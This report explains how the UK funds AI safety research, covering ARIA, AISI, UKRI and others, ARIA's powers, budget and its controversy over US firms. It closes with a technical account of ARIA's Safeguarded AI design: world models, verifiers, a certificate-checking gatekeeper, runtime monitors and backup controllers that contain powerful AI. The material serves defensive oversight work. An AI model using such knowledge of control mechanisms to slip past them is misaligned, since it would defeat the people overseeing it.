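# ARIA and the public funding of AI safety research in the United Kingdom

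## Why governments fund AI safety research, and which British bodies do it

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse. Frontier companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models, do much of this research. The British government also funds some, mainly through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created in 2022 to fund high-risk research, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the government. UK Research and Innovation, the Alan Turing Institute and the Laboratory for AI Security Research play smaller roles.

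"Safety" covers quite different kinds of work. Alignment research looks for ways to make an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) describes one such method, debate, in which two copies of a model argue and criticise each other's reasoning, and a human judge decides between them. The aim is to let the judge assess answers too difficult to check unaided. Research on dangerous capabilities measures what an existing model can do, for example whether a chatbot gives an amateur enough help to break into a company's network. Other projects try to protect society from people who misuse AI, whatever the companies do to their models. One example is the national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more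 funding to guard against AI risks*.

The case for public money is easiest to make for measurement and protection against attack. Protection against attack is an old duty of the state. AISI's founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), pointed out that most tests of the leading models took place inside the companies, where no outsider could verify the results, and that tests bearing on national security require secret knowledge that only governments hold. Public funding for alignment is harder to justify, because the companies that build the systems and profit from them could be expected to pay to make them work properly.

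### The economic case

The usual argument for government funding starts from the premise that safety knowledge is a public good. In economics, this means that one person's use leaves no less for others, and that the producer cannot easily exclude people who have not paid. A published training method fits this description well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training, began as a safety technique. Companies across the industry now use it, including many that spent nothing on inventing it.

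Each developer therefore has some reason to wait for another to pay. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) treats this as a coordination problem and proposes that the government top up developers' contributions using a formula that favours projects with broad support. In the standard version of the formula, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four companies gave £1 million each, the project would receive £16 million, including £12 million from the state. If a single company gave £4 million, the state would add nothing.

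*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a shortage of exploratory research is likely because a laboratory has to pay for it up front, while much of the benefit goes to others. This is an inference from how research works in general, and it does not include an estimate of the shortage's size.

The argument for public funding also assumes that AI accidents and misuse hurt people who never bought the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual images made with AI without the consent of the person shown. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that does not appear in the developer's accounts. A company has even less reason to spend money on preventing harm that is diffuse, slow to appear or difficult to trace.

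If both premises hold, companies will tend to invest less in safety than would be best for everyone. They can also underinvest when no third party is harmed. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) analyses a market in which one provider rents out a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbot sometimes gives customers unqualified legal advice about cancellations. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is a + b/n^β, where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for the remaining errors, n is the effective amount of safety training data, and β sets how fast extra data reduce the errors.

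More safety training by the provider saves the agencies money, but the provider recovers only the share of the saving that it can negotiate in its fee, so it may invest too little. The agencies, however, compete for the same customers and on the whole spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. So, contrary to the popular view, competition does not always reduce safety, at least for the everyday errors that the model covers. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and real markets may or may not resemble the one the model assumes.

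Even a sound argument that companies underinvest in safety is not enough to justify research grants, because a government could instead make companies liable for the harm they cause, require them to insure against it, or set a minimum safety standard. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard raises investment, though a strict one cuts profits and may drive the provider out of the market. Grants suit research whose results nobody can own, but they do little to make a careless company take more care.

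Safety knowledge also spreads between countries as easily as between companies, so a method that British taxpayers pay for will help American developers at least as much as British ones. The government accepted this in 2023, when it promised to make AISI's work available to the world. It expected the country to benefit in other ways, through better-informed regulation, a British hub for safety research, and faster adoption of AI once people had reason to trust it.

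### Two objections

Sceptics of public funding say that companies need reliable products anyway, since a chatbot that insults customers sells badly. Delaney and colleagues list reputation, regulation and usefulness as commercial motives for safety work, and they found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024.

Defenders of public funding point out that those papers cluster in a few areas. Better use of human feedback accounted for 39 per cent, and another 24 per cent dealt with interpretability, the attempt to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people understand. Two papers covered safety by design, which includes formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways, and none covered multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks when AI systems interact. Delaney and colleagues did not expect the companies' incentives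 to grow much stronger in either field, or in research that deliberately builds small examples of misaligned models to study them. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme deals with proofs and its Scaling Trust programme with interacting agents, so on this evidence the agency chose sensible areas to fund.

However, this evidence is a little thin, because the count is more than two years old and includes only what companies chose to publish as papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers a larger collection of 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five companies and six American universities, up to March 2025. Attention is uneven in this collection too, and the companies concentrate on work before a model's release.

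The other objection is that safety research can speed up capabilities and so bring forward the dangers it is meant to prevent. Human feedback is again the standard example, because it made models more helpful and therefore easier to sell. Delaney and colleagues concede that there is no clear boundary between safety research and capabilities research. One common reply is that a method can be worth having if it adds more to safety than to capability. Another is that funders can choose subjects with little commercial use.

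A drawback of the second reply is that companies have little reason to adopt a method that does nothing for their products, so a public funder may end up with sound research that nobody applies. If the method is commercially valuable, the companies would probably have developed it themselves. Public money is useful for methods between these two cases, and that range is probably narrower than the general argument about public goods suggests.

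### Additionality

Policy analysts use the term "additionality" for the extent to which work would not have happened without the funding. Suppose a ministry gives a laboratory £1 million for a study that the laboratory would otherwise have paid for itself. However good the study is, the grant has produced no extra research on that subject and has only freed £1 million of the laboratory's own money. If the study would have gone ahead two years later, the grant has brought it forward by two years. If the grant pays for someone who would otherwise have done similar work at a company, the only gain may be that the results become public.

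The economic case concerns the market as a whole, so it cannot establish whether a particular grant is needed. Companies may well underinvest in safety overall, yet a given award may still pay for work they would have done anyway. This problem is greater in AI safety than in most sciences because the most likely alternative funders are wealthy and already employ safety researchers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology required AISI to concentrate on research that others in academia or industry could not or did not take forward.

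The rule is hard to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, and a field may be empty because it is unpromising. Delaney and colleagues did not assess how promising each approach is, so their list of gaps does not show which ones deserve funding. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, offers one way to sort the candidates. Its respondents counted an area as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvements, and an ordinary grant programme can handle that sum. Important areas that scored low on tractability, such as supply chain security, may need large, long commitments that usually have to come from governments.

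### The British funders

Until July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) both housed AISI and sponsored ARIA. Prime Minister Andy Burnham then broke up the department. According to the Cabinet Office's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and science moved to a renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). The fact sheet does not mention ARIA or UK Research and Innovation, but Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* places research funding with DBIST. Verdict also reports that supporters of the change expect science to carry more weight inside a large economic department, while critics fear a loss of focus on AI safety.

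UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is the umbrella body for the seven research councils, which fund much of the research in British universities. Its most relevant programme is Responsible AI UK (RAI UK), a consortium led by the University of Southampton. UKRI gave the consortium £31 million in June 2023 (*£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*), though RAI UK has since put the figure at £35 million. The call for RAI UK's *Keystone Projects* offered three to five research consortia between £2 million and £3.5 million each for up to 47 months. The winners named in UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* study the use of AI in health and social care, law enforcement and financial services, which is quite different from alignment research.

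UKRI has traditionally relied on expert reviewers to choose among applications, and the number of applications has become a strain. Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI* sets a target of halving processing times by 2031. The measures from October 2026 include a trial in which staff reject weak applications before review, and more freedom for programme directors to choose how to assess each call. These changes make UKRI a little more like ARIA, where a single programme director designs a programme and picks its projects.

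The Alan Turing Institute, founded in 2015, is the national institute for data science and AI. UKRI provides its core public funding through the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, including £100 million announced in 2024 (UKRI, *£100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute announced*). The institute worked on a wide range of subjects, including health, the environment and defence, until ministers pressed it to do more defence work (Times Higher Education, *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*). UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, from spring 2026, found clear scientific excellence but judged strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. By 30 November, reviewers saw "positive progress" on value for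 money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) is smaller and had a security purpose from the start. LASR (2024) announced £8.2 million from the government's Integrated Security Fund, with The Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the company Plexal as partners. The Turing's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* describes a remit covering risks both to and from AI. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, is among the public bodies involved. *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* describes the £8.2 million as initial funding that ministers invited private companies to add to.

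AISI grew out of a taskforce with an initial £100 million. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reported that the October 2026 Budget gave it another £120 million. The sums in the table cover different periods and purposes, so adding them up would badly overstate what Britain spends on alignment.

| Body | Role | Parent body | Kind of award | Order of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA | Funds high-risk research in many fields | DSIT until July 2026; research funding then went to DBIST | Project funding within programmes | Hundreds of millions of pounds, for all fields |
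| AISI | Tests frontier models and studies their safety | Cabinet Office since July 2026 | Research by its own staff; grants to outside researchers | £100 million at the start (2023); £120 million more (October 2026) |
| UKRI, including Responsible AI UK | Funds university research | DSIT until July 2026; research funding then went to DBIST | Competitive grants, often to consortia | £31 million for Responsible AI UK (2023), later £35 million |
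| Alan Turing Institute | National institute for data science and AI | Receives core funding from UKRI | Mostly its own research and partnerships | £100 million (2024), for all its work |
| LASR | Research on the security of AI and on threats from it | Partnership of government, universities and industry | Research with its partners | £8.2 million (November 2024) |

The main dates run as follows:

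- February 2022: the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act becomes law.
- April 2023: the government announces the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- November 2023: the Taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute.
- November 2024: the government launches LASR.
- February 2025: the AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- July 2026: the prime minister breaks up DSIT, and AISI moves to the Cabinet Office.
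- October 2026: the Budget sets aside a further £120 million for AISI.

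## ARIA: its legal powers, its budget and the way it chooses projects

ARIA began as a proposal by Dominic Cummings, an adviser to then prime minister Boris Johnson, for a British version of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The United States set up DARPA in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the agency contributed to the technologies behind the internet, stealth aircraft and GPS. Other European governments have tried to copy it. According to Reuters' *German and Dutch strategic innovation agencies to collaborate on AI chip design*, Germany set up its agency in 2019 and the Netherlands followed in September 2026 with €500 million.

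The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022) set out the features of the American model that the government hoped to borrow. In that model, programme managers run long programmes and steer many separate projects towards one ambitious goal. They have wide freedom over spending, and the agency accepts that it will miss most of its goals. The department expected some value even from failures, for example when researchers pursuing one technology come across another.

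ARIA was modelled on DARPA, but DARPA belongs to the Department of Defense, which can buy whatever works. ARIA has no such customer, so it relies on a company, an investor or another part of government to take up its results. In AI safety the obvious users are the frontier companies, and nobody can make them adopt a method that ARIA has funded.

### What the Act provides

The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* gives ARIA its powers. The agency may do research itself or fund others to do it, through grants, loans, prizes or investments in companies. It may also fund work outside the United Kingdom.

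Section 3 of the Act lets ARIA "give particular weight" to the large benefits that might come from research with a high risk of failure. It does not require ARIA to do so, although ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, wrote in ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* (2026) that the Act "mandates" a high appetite for risk. In practice, the section is probably useful as a defence, since it makes it harder to argue that ARIA misused money merely because a project failed.

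Ministers cannot dissolve ARIA until ten years after the Act passed, in late February 2032. Even then they must consult the agency and win a vote in both Houses of Parliament. But under section 4 the Secretary of State "may" make grants to ARIA but does not have to, so a hostile minister could cut the agency's funding without dissolving it. Parliament could also repeal the Act at any time.

ARIA is exempt from freedom-of-information law because Parliament did not add it to the public authorities covered by the Freedom of Information Act 2000. No clause of the ARIA Act states the exemption. Schedule 3 of the ARIA Act amends several other laws so that "public authority" means a body under the 2000 Act or ARIA, which would be unnecessary if the 2000 Act already covered ARIA. ARIA must still keep public records, answer to the Parliamentary Ombudsman, publish an annual report and submit its accounts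 to the Comptroller and Auditor General.

As passed, the Act exempted ARIA from procurement rules by excluding it from the definition of a "contracting authority", a public body that must follow set procedures when it buys things. The clause that did this for the main British regulations has since been removed and only its Scottish counterpart remains, so the Act alone no longer determines which procurement rules apply to ARIA outside Scotland. The agency publishes a quarterly list of planned purchases with the method for each. One list (ARIA, 2026) includes an £8.3 million contract for partners on a neurotechnology programme, to be awarded by competition, and a £35,000 direct award for transcription software.

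The government kept more control over ARIA's board than over its research. The Secretary of State appoints the chair and most of the other non-executive members, and can remove them on any grounds he or she considers appropriate. Non-executive members must form a majority of the board. The Secretary of State appointed the first chief executive, but the chair chooses later ones, and the minister can block a choice only on national security grounds. Ministers can also demand information and attach conditions to their grants. They can give ARIA binding orders on national security grounds, for instance to end a partnership, but the Act gives them no general power to pick or veto research projects.

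### Who runs it

Ilan Gur, the founding chief executive, left the post on 1 February 2026. Kathleen Fisher took over the next day on a five-year contract. She had led DARPA's Information Innovation Office and, in an earlier spell there, created a programme on secure software for military systems. Her field includes formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software behaves as intended. Safeguarded AI depends on the same family of techniques.

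Clifford remains chair, and his term runs to August 2030. He co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First and advised the prime minister on AI. Pippy James is deputy chief executive. Since the break-up of DSIT, ARIA's sponsor has been the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to ARIA's *Become a programme director*.

ARIA has particular ties to Google, one of the frontier AI companies. Max Jaderberg, a non-executive board member, is chief AI officer at Isomorphic Labs, which belongs to Google's parent company. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is an external adviser, and DeepMind is also an unpaid partner that gives ARIA's researchers access to AI tools. Board members must declare their interests, and ARIA publishes the declarations. A British agency would struggle to find people who know the field and have no such ties, but the ties matter when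 ARIA decides which safety research the companies are neglecting.

### From an idea to an award

ARIA starts by hiring programme directors, who may be scientists, engineers or entrepreneurs. Each director defines an "opportunity space", an area that looks important and that few others are exploring. In ARIA's *Opportunity spaces*, Fisher describes these spaces as "hypotheses about the future" and distinguishes them from ordinary funding themes. Safeguarded AI belongs to the space called Mathematics for Safe AI, and Scaling Trust belongs to Trust Everything, Everywhere.

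Within the space, the director writes a programme thesis, an argument that a particular goal is worth reaching and might be reachable. ARIA publishes the thesis so that researchers can criticise it. The agency's executives then approve or reject the programme. They approved eight in the year to March 2026, bringing the total to 15.

ARIA then issues an open call for proposals. For Precision Mitochondria, a programme on engineering mitochondrial DNA, ARIA (2025) planned to divide £55 million among 10 to 15 projects lasting from six months to five years. It planned to make the awards about eight months after the competition began. The programme director chooses the projects and can select ones that complement each other, whereas a panel judging each proposal separately might pick several versions of the same idea. Directors can also give smaller seed grants to ideas outside the main programme.

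Teams funded by ARIA report every quarter. If the work is on track, ARIA pays in arrears for costs it has verified. A break clause in its research agreements also lets it stop future payments with 60 days' notice. At the end of March 2026 these agreements were worth £514 million in total, of which £370 million was still to be spent. In principle, ARIA could cancel most of the remaining sum within about two months.

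Directors use this freedom. ARIA cancelled part of Safeguarded AI after technical progress elsewhere changed the director's view of what was needed. It also doubled its investment in Scaling Compute, a programme on cheaper AI hardware, by adding a £50 million laboratory where start-ups can test their designs.

With a conventional research-council grant, by contrast, the applicant usually proposes the project, several specialists review it in writing, and a panel ranks it against the others. The council funds proposals in rank order until the money runs out. A grant then normally runs to its end unless something goes badly wrong, and nobody at the council is responsible for making separate grants contribute to a single result.

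Peer review divides the judgement among many people, so one person's enthusiasm does little to help a weak proposal. Critics usually complain that it favours cautious work, because a single hostile reviewer can block an unusual idea. A programme director can back a proposal that most reviewers would reject, but can also commit tens of millions of pounds to a mistaken thesis. A team that hired people for a five-year project may also lose its income in 60 days.

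The case for letting directors choose projects is fairly strong in AI safety. The field is young, and its experts disagree about which approaches could work, so a panel's average score may not mean much. But the people who know enough to direct such a programme tend to be committed to one of those approaches already. The method therefore depends heavily on whom ARIA hires and on whether anyone inside the agency can tell directors when they are wrong.

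ARIA appears to share this worry. Its latest list of top strategic risks has two new entries, one about how it selects and challenges programmes and the other about managing its portfolio too passively. To address the second, it now reviews every programme annually. To improve selection, it hired a chief technology officer, Ant Rowstron, in June 2025. By March 2026 he had become chief AI scientist, charged with helping researchers use AI, and ARIA was planning a new post of chief science and technology officer to maintain technical standards.

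### The budget

The government's research and development roadmap of July 2020 set out plans to invest £800 million in the new agency, and ministers reaffirmed the sum in the spending reviews of 2020 and 2021. The encyclopedia article *Advanced Research and Invention Agency* describes this as a budget for about five years and puts the 2025 Spending Review settlement at a minimum of £1 billion for 2025 to 2029. The same review gave UKRI £38.6 billion, so ARIA is a small experiment within a much larger system, even if the periods do not match exactly.

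ARIA spent slowly at first. It spent £30.7 million in 2024–25 and £152.3 million in 2025–26, when Parliament had authorised £183.9 million. The agency says the gap arose because it adjusts funding as evidence comes in and does not try to use up its limit. That policy is sensible for high-risk research, since a funder that must spend its whole budget by 31 March will struggle to cancel projects late in the financial year.

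The table shows how ARIA divided its research and development spending. "Activation Partners" are organisations ARIA pays to provide fellowships, courses for company founders, engineering services and similar support.

| Area | 2024–25 (£m) | 2025–26 (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| Nature Computes Better (cheaper AI hardware) | 6.5 | 23.1 |
| Activation Partners | 3.3 | 17.7 |
| Scoping Our Planet | 1.2 | 17.5 |
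| Smarter Robot Bodies | 1.5 | 16.9 |
| Scalable Neural Interfaces | 1.7 | 15.1 |
| Mathematics for Safe AI | 2.3 | 14.6 |
| Programmable Plants | 0 | 12.5 |
| Future Proofing Our Climate and Weather | 0 | 8.7 |
| AI Scientist | 0 | 1.5 |
| Trust Everything, Everywhere | 0 | 0.3 |
| Everything else | less than 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 16.5 | 128.5 |

Mathematics for Safe AI took about 11 per cent of the total in 2025–26. Adding Trust Everything, Everywhere brings the share to just under 12 per cent, as its Scaling Trust programme had barely begun. These figures cover work done during the year, so they exclude money that ARIA had promised but not yet paid.

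ARIA also spent about one and a half times as much on making AI hardware cheaper as it did on these two areas together. People who worry that public funders are speeding up AI capabilities have more reason to object to this spending than to Safeguarded AI. The spending is within ARIA's purpose, because Parliament created it to seek breakthroughs in any science and gave it no special duty towards safety.

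### The dispute over American firms

In 2026 the news site Democracy for Sale and the Guardian investigated where ARIA's money had gone. In *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, Amin and Wichers used the agency's published award records. They traced £52 million, or 13 per cent of the £400 million ARIA had allocated in two years, to twelve firms. Nine were based in the United States, and the other three had American headquarters and had set up British arms shortly before winning their awards.

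| Recipient | Award | Purpose | What the reporters found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar VC | £10.9m | Fellowships for AI researchers | Set up a British subsidiary one day before the award |
| Rain Neuromorphics | Nearly £9m | Energy-efficient AI | Had backing from Sam Altman of OpenAI; may no longer be trading |
| Fifty Years | £7m | Courses for scientists who want to start companies | An American venture capital firm |
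| Normal Computing | £6m | An AI business | Opened its British arm three weeks before its deal began; had backing from Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google |
| Venture Café | £5.4m | Networking events in three cities | Set up its British arm on the day it won the contract |
| Motif Neurotech | £5m | A wearable device for people with mental health problems | Had already raised more than £13m privately |

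Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, told the reporters that the Act requires ARIA to benefit the United Kingdom, and that it was unclear how funding American venture capital and technology firms did so. Her comment is not a committee finding. Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, accused the government of using taxpayers' money to expand the power of American technology companies.

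ARIA replied that over 80 per cent of its funding goes to teams based in the UK. A spokesperson said that it funds foreign organisations in order to bring scientific capabilities to Britain, and that its contracts include protections to keep the benefits there. Normal Computing said that ARIA had made a British presence a condition of its award, and that the company had since put about 150 per cent of the award's value back into the country. Motif said that more than half of its award pays for work by a British start-up, Mint Neuro.

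The two sides' figures are compatible. According to ARIA's accounts, 14.6 per cent of new awards by value went outside the UK in 2025–26, which fits its claim. But a percentage based on where a team works can count an American company's British subsidiary as British, whereas Amin and Wichers looked at ownership. The argument is about where the jobs, patents and profits will eventually end up, which neither figure measures.

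ARIA requires foreign Activation Partners to set up operations in Britain and do all the contracted work there, so the dates on which the subsidiaries appeared prove little, even if they look suspicious. Pillar VC, Fifty Years and Venture Café are all Activation Partners, and their awards make up £23.3 million of the £52 million. That money pays for fellowships, courses and events in Britain, and ARIA's rules bar the partners from using it as investment capital for their own funds. It is still fair to ask why British organisations could not have done this work, and the reporters' evidence does not settle that question.

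ARIA reports that Pillar's fellowship drew more than 600 applications and placed its first 18 fellows in British laboratories, and that the Fifty Years course has led to 26 new companies, which have raised over £7.5 million. These early figures come from the funder and measure activity more than scientific progress. Some of the companies would probably have started anyway.

Rain Neuromorphics is the most awkward case for ARIA. The New York Post reported in 2025 that the company was seeking emergency finance, and ARIA has closed one of its two contracts with it. Section 3 of the Act allows for losses such as a failed hardware start-up, and since ARIA normally pays in arrears, Rain may have received much less than the £9 million it was awarded. But the company ran short of money so soon after its award in October 2024 that it raises doubts about how carefully ARIA checked Rain's finances.

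Onwurah's legal argument is weaker than her political one. The Act requires ARIA to "have regard to the desirability" of benefiting the United Kingdom through economic benefit, scientific innovation or quality of life. ARIA must therefore consider British benefit, but the Act does not require every award to produce it. Gareth Davies, the Comptroller and Auditor General, gave ARIA's accounts a clean opinion in July 2026, including a finding that it had spent its money on the purposes Parliament intended. Such an audit checks whether spending was lawful and properly recorded, not whether an award to Pillar VC was good value.

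ARIA also came under pressure from the House of Lords. Fisher responded that keeping science firms in the country is "not only Aria's responsibility", according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). She is partly right, because a research funder cannot change the conditions that lead a start-up to move to California for investment. But ARIA says it funds foreign firms to bring capabilities to Britain, so it shares responsibility for whether they stay. Two weeks later the agency went ahead with five more Activation Partners, announced in *Building on what works and going further* (2026).

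The contractual protections are the most important part of ARIA's defence, but outsiders cannot easily check them. ARIA normally takes neither shares nor intellectual property rights in the companies it funds. Amin and Wichers understood that it charges a royalty when a company commercialises the results abroad, but could not establish how this works in practice. ARIA could answer much of the criticism by publishing the terms, with commercial details removed.

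Freedom-of-information law would normally let journalists request such contracts, but ARIA is exempt. Cummings wanted the exemption to spare the agency red tape, and answering requests would certainly add noticeable work for an agency that had 86 staff in March 2026. Democracy for Sale won a legal challenge in 2025 that obliges ARIA to answer requests for environmental information, which fall under separate rules. The public can therefore request papers about ARIA's climate-cooling experiments but has no equivalent right to see a Safeguarded AI contract.

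## Safeguarded AI as first designed: mathematical guarantees for AI systems

ARIA launched the Safeguarded AI research programme in spring 2024, with £59 million to spend over four years. The programme aimed to show that an AI system in charge of something important, such as an electricity grid, can come with a mathematical guarantee that it will very rarely cause harm. David Dalrymple ("davidad") designed the programme and became its first director. He had worked as a senior software engineer at Twitter, co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, and spent about five years working out how mathematics might make AI trustworthy. In ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), he compared the assurances he wanted with those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

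*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's thesis, started from the weaknesses of existing safety tests. A company usually puts a fixed set of questions to its model and counts the dangerous answers, or asks skilled people to provoke the worst behaviour they can. These tests can reveal a problem, but testers who find none have learned rather little, because the public will try questions the testers did not think of, and programmers can build the model into larger programs that use it in new ways. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered every situation in an agreed range, including those nobody had tried.

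A few months later, he and 16 co-authors turned the idea into a general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024). The paper uses the name "guaranteed safe AI" for any approach that gives an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. The co-authors included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, well-known researchers who worry about advanced AI. These three and Dalrymple trace the paper to Britain's 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where they discovered how similar their plans were.

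The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate later fell below 0.4 per cent per decade as engineers learned more about structures. The comparison makes the approach look a little stronger than it is, because a bridge stays in one place and people don't try to manipulate it into failing, as they do with AI systems.

### The three parts of a guarantee

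Dalrymple and colleagues build the guarantee from a world model, a specification and a verifier.

The world model is a mathematical description of the environment in which the AI system acts, and engineers use it to calculate what each action may cause. For an electricity grid, it would cover the power stations, the lines between them and the likely changes in demand. It can leave out anything that does not affect safety.

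The specification is a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable. Dalrymple's thesis contains a sample, which amounts to this in words:

P(the AI system harms someone who would have escaped harm if it had done nothing) < 0.0001

The verifier checks whether the AI system meets the specification within the world model. Ideally it produces a certificate, a mathematical object that other people can check with little computation. The complete guarantee is that, for every starting condition in the agreed range, the probability of harm under the model stays below a stated bound, in this case one in 10,000.

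Researchers can already prove some properties of AI systems without a world model, such as that tiny changes to a picture never alter how a program labels it. But physical harm happens outside the program, so a proof about harm needs a mathematical description of the world outside it.

The world model must also account for uncertainty. Where engineers have good statistics, it can use probabilities, such as the chance that a power station fails on a given day. Where they do not, it can specify a range of possible behaviours, and the proof must hold for all of them. A grid model might allow household demand to take any value between two limits without modelling its causes. This makes the proof more trustworthy but harder to obtain, because the controller must cope with combinations of conditions that may never occur.

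The word "guaranteed" can refer to assurances of quite different strengths. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a reliable bound with a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary testing and automated attacks fall in the lower levels, and they count only level 8 and above as strong guarantees. The paper's formal definition is looser, though, and includes estimates that approach the right answer only as computing time increases.

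### The gatekeeper

The gatekeeper is a system that lets another AI act only when its actions come with a certificate. Dalrymple planned to build it out of existing frontier models, in roughly this order:

1. Engineers make several copies of a frontier model and train each one further for a particular job.
2. Some copies help the people affected to discuss risks and benefits and to turn their conclusions into a specification. Others question experts or read scientific papers and data, and propose improvements to the world model.
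3. People review every proposed change, much as programmers review each other's code.
4. Another copy learns to run the grid (or whatever the task is), while an AI system searches for a certificate that this new controller meets the specification.
5. A simple program, which mathematicians have proved correct, checks the certificate. If the attempt fails, the software can return an example of a situation in which the controller breaks the specification, and training continues with that example.
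6. Once the check succeeds, representatives of the people affected decide whether the benefits outweigh the risk. Only then does the controller go into use.

Dalrymple limited the assistants that help write models and specifications to roughly human ability, presumably because people have to follow their work. The AI that produces the controller could be far more capable than any person, but it would never act on the world directly. Its users would receive a controller for one task instead of a general-purpose chatbot. People would not need to trust this AI, because a false certificate would fail the check, but they would have to trust the checking program, the world model and the specification.

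Because a certificate issued in advance can become worthless if the world changes, Dalrymple wanted a runtime monitor to compare incoming measurements with the world model while the controller is working. If the grid behaved in ways that are almost impossible according to the model, the monitor would raise an alarm.

Switching the controller off may be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot safely lose its controller mid-journey. Such a system needs a backup controller that may perform worse but that engineers can verify more thoroughly. A backup for the grid might keep large reserves running at great expense until the danger passes.

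In one version of the design, the main controller proposes an action, and the verifier must confirm that the backup could very probably restore safety after that action. If the confirmation fails or takes too long, the backup takes over at once. The backup can very probably restore safety at that point because the verifier confirmed this before the previous action. If the system starts in a state that the backup can handle, the same reasoning applies to each step of the run, although the small chances of failure add up.

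The thesis was about more than better grids. Dalrymple hoped to convince governments and companies that they could agree to use very powerful AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In a simplified game-theory model, he found that such an agreement could hold if the cautious route took less than 15 years to make the world safe enough for unrestricted AI, and meanwhile yielded more than 5 per cent of unrestricted AI's potential value. A successful grid controller would be evidence that the method works somewhere, but would give a government very little evidence about either of those figures.

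### A certificate for a grid controller

Suppose the programme had produced an AI controller that balances a national grid. Every second, it decides how much power to draw from batteries and power stations so that supply matches demand. If supply falls too far short, the grid's frequency drops below the threshold at which protective equipment starts to disconnect customers. The specification counts every state below that threshold as unsafe.

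One type of certificate on Dalrymple's list is a barrier certificate. It consists of a function B that assigns a number to each state of the grid, and the number works as a kind of danger score. B must meet three conditions:

- It is never negative.
- It is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- With this controller in charge, it rises on average by at most c from one step to the next, whatever safe state the grid is in.

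If B meets them all, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most B(start) + cT.

To prove this, suppose we stop the clock when the grid first becomes unsafe, or after T steps if it hasn't by then. B begins at B(start) and rises by at most c per step on average, so its average value when the clock stops is at most B(start) + cT. Let p be the chance that the grid becomes unsafe within those T steps. B is at least 1 in the runs that end in an unsafe state and at least 0 in the others, so its average is at least p. Therefore p is at most B(start) + cT.

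Let B(start) be 0.0001, c be 0.000001 and T be 1,000. The bound is then

0.0001 + 0.000001 × 1,000 = 0.0011,

or about one chance in 900. This is 11 times the limit in Dalrymple's sample specification, so a gatekeeper that applied his limit would refuse to let the controller run.

A thousand one-second steps last less than 17 minutes, and the bound rises over longer periods. It is about 0.1 after 100,000 steps, a little more than a day, and exceeds 1 after a million steps, which makes it useless because no probability is greater than 1. Issuing a new certificate every 17 minutes would not solve the problem, because the risks from successive periods accumulate. Engineers therefore look for a B that makes c as small as possible. If c is zero, the bound stays at B(start) however long the controller runs, but random disturbances often make a c of zero impossible.

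Finding a suitable B is difficult. No known method works for every system, the range of possible functions is enormous, and a failed search does not show that the controller is unsafe. Checking a proposed B is easier because each condition concerns only one state or one step, so the checker does not have to trace every way the next 1,000 steps might unfold. Similarly, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, but a single multiplication confirms that they are 83 and 97.

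Checking still takes a lot of computation. A grid has infinitely many possible states, so a computer cannot try them one by one. Instead, it must divide them into regions and calculate limits on B that hold throughout each one, and the number of regions can grow very quickly as the grid gets bigger. But the checking program itself can be small. For formal proofs, Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that it takes a few hundred lines of human-written code, which experts can inspect closely.

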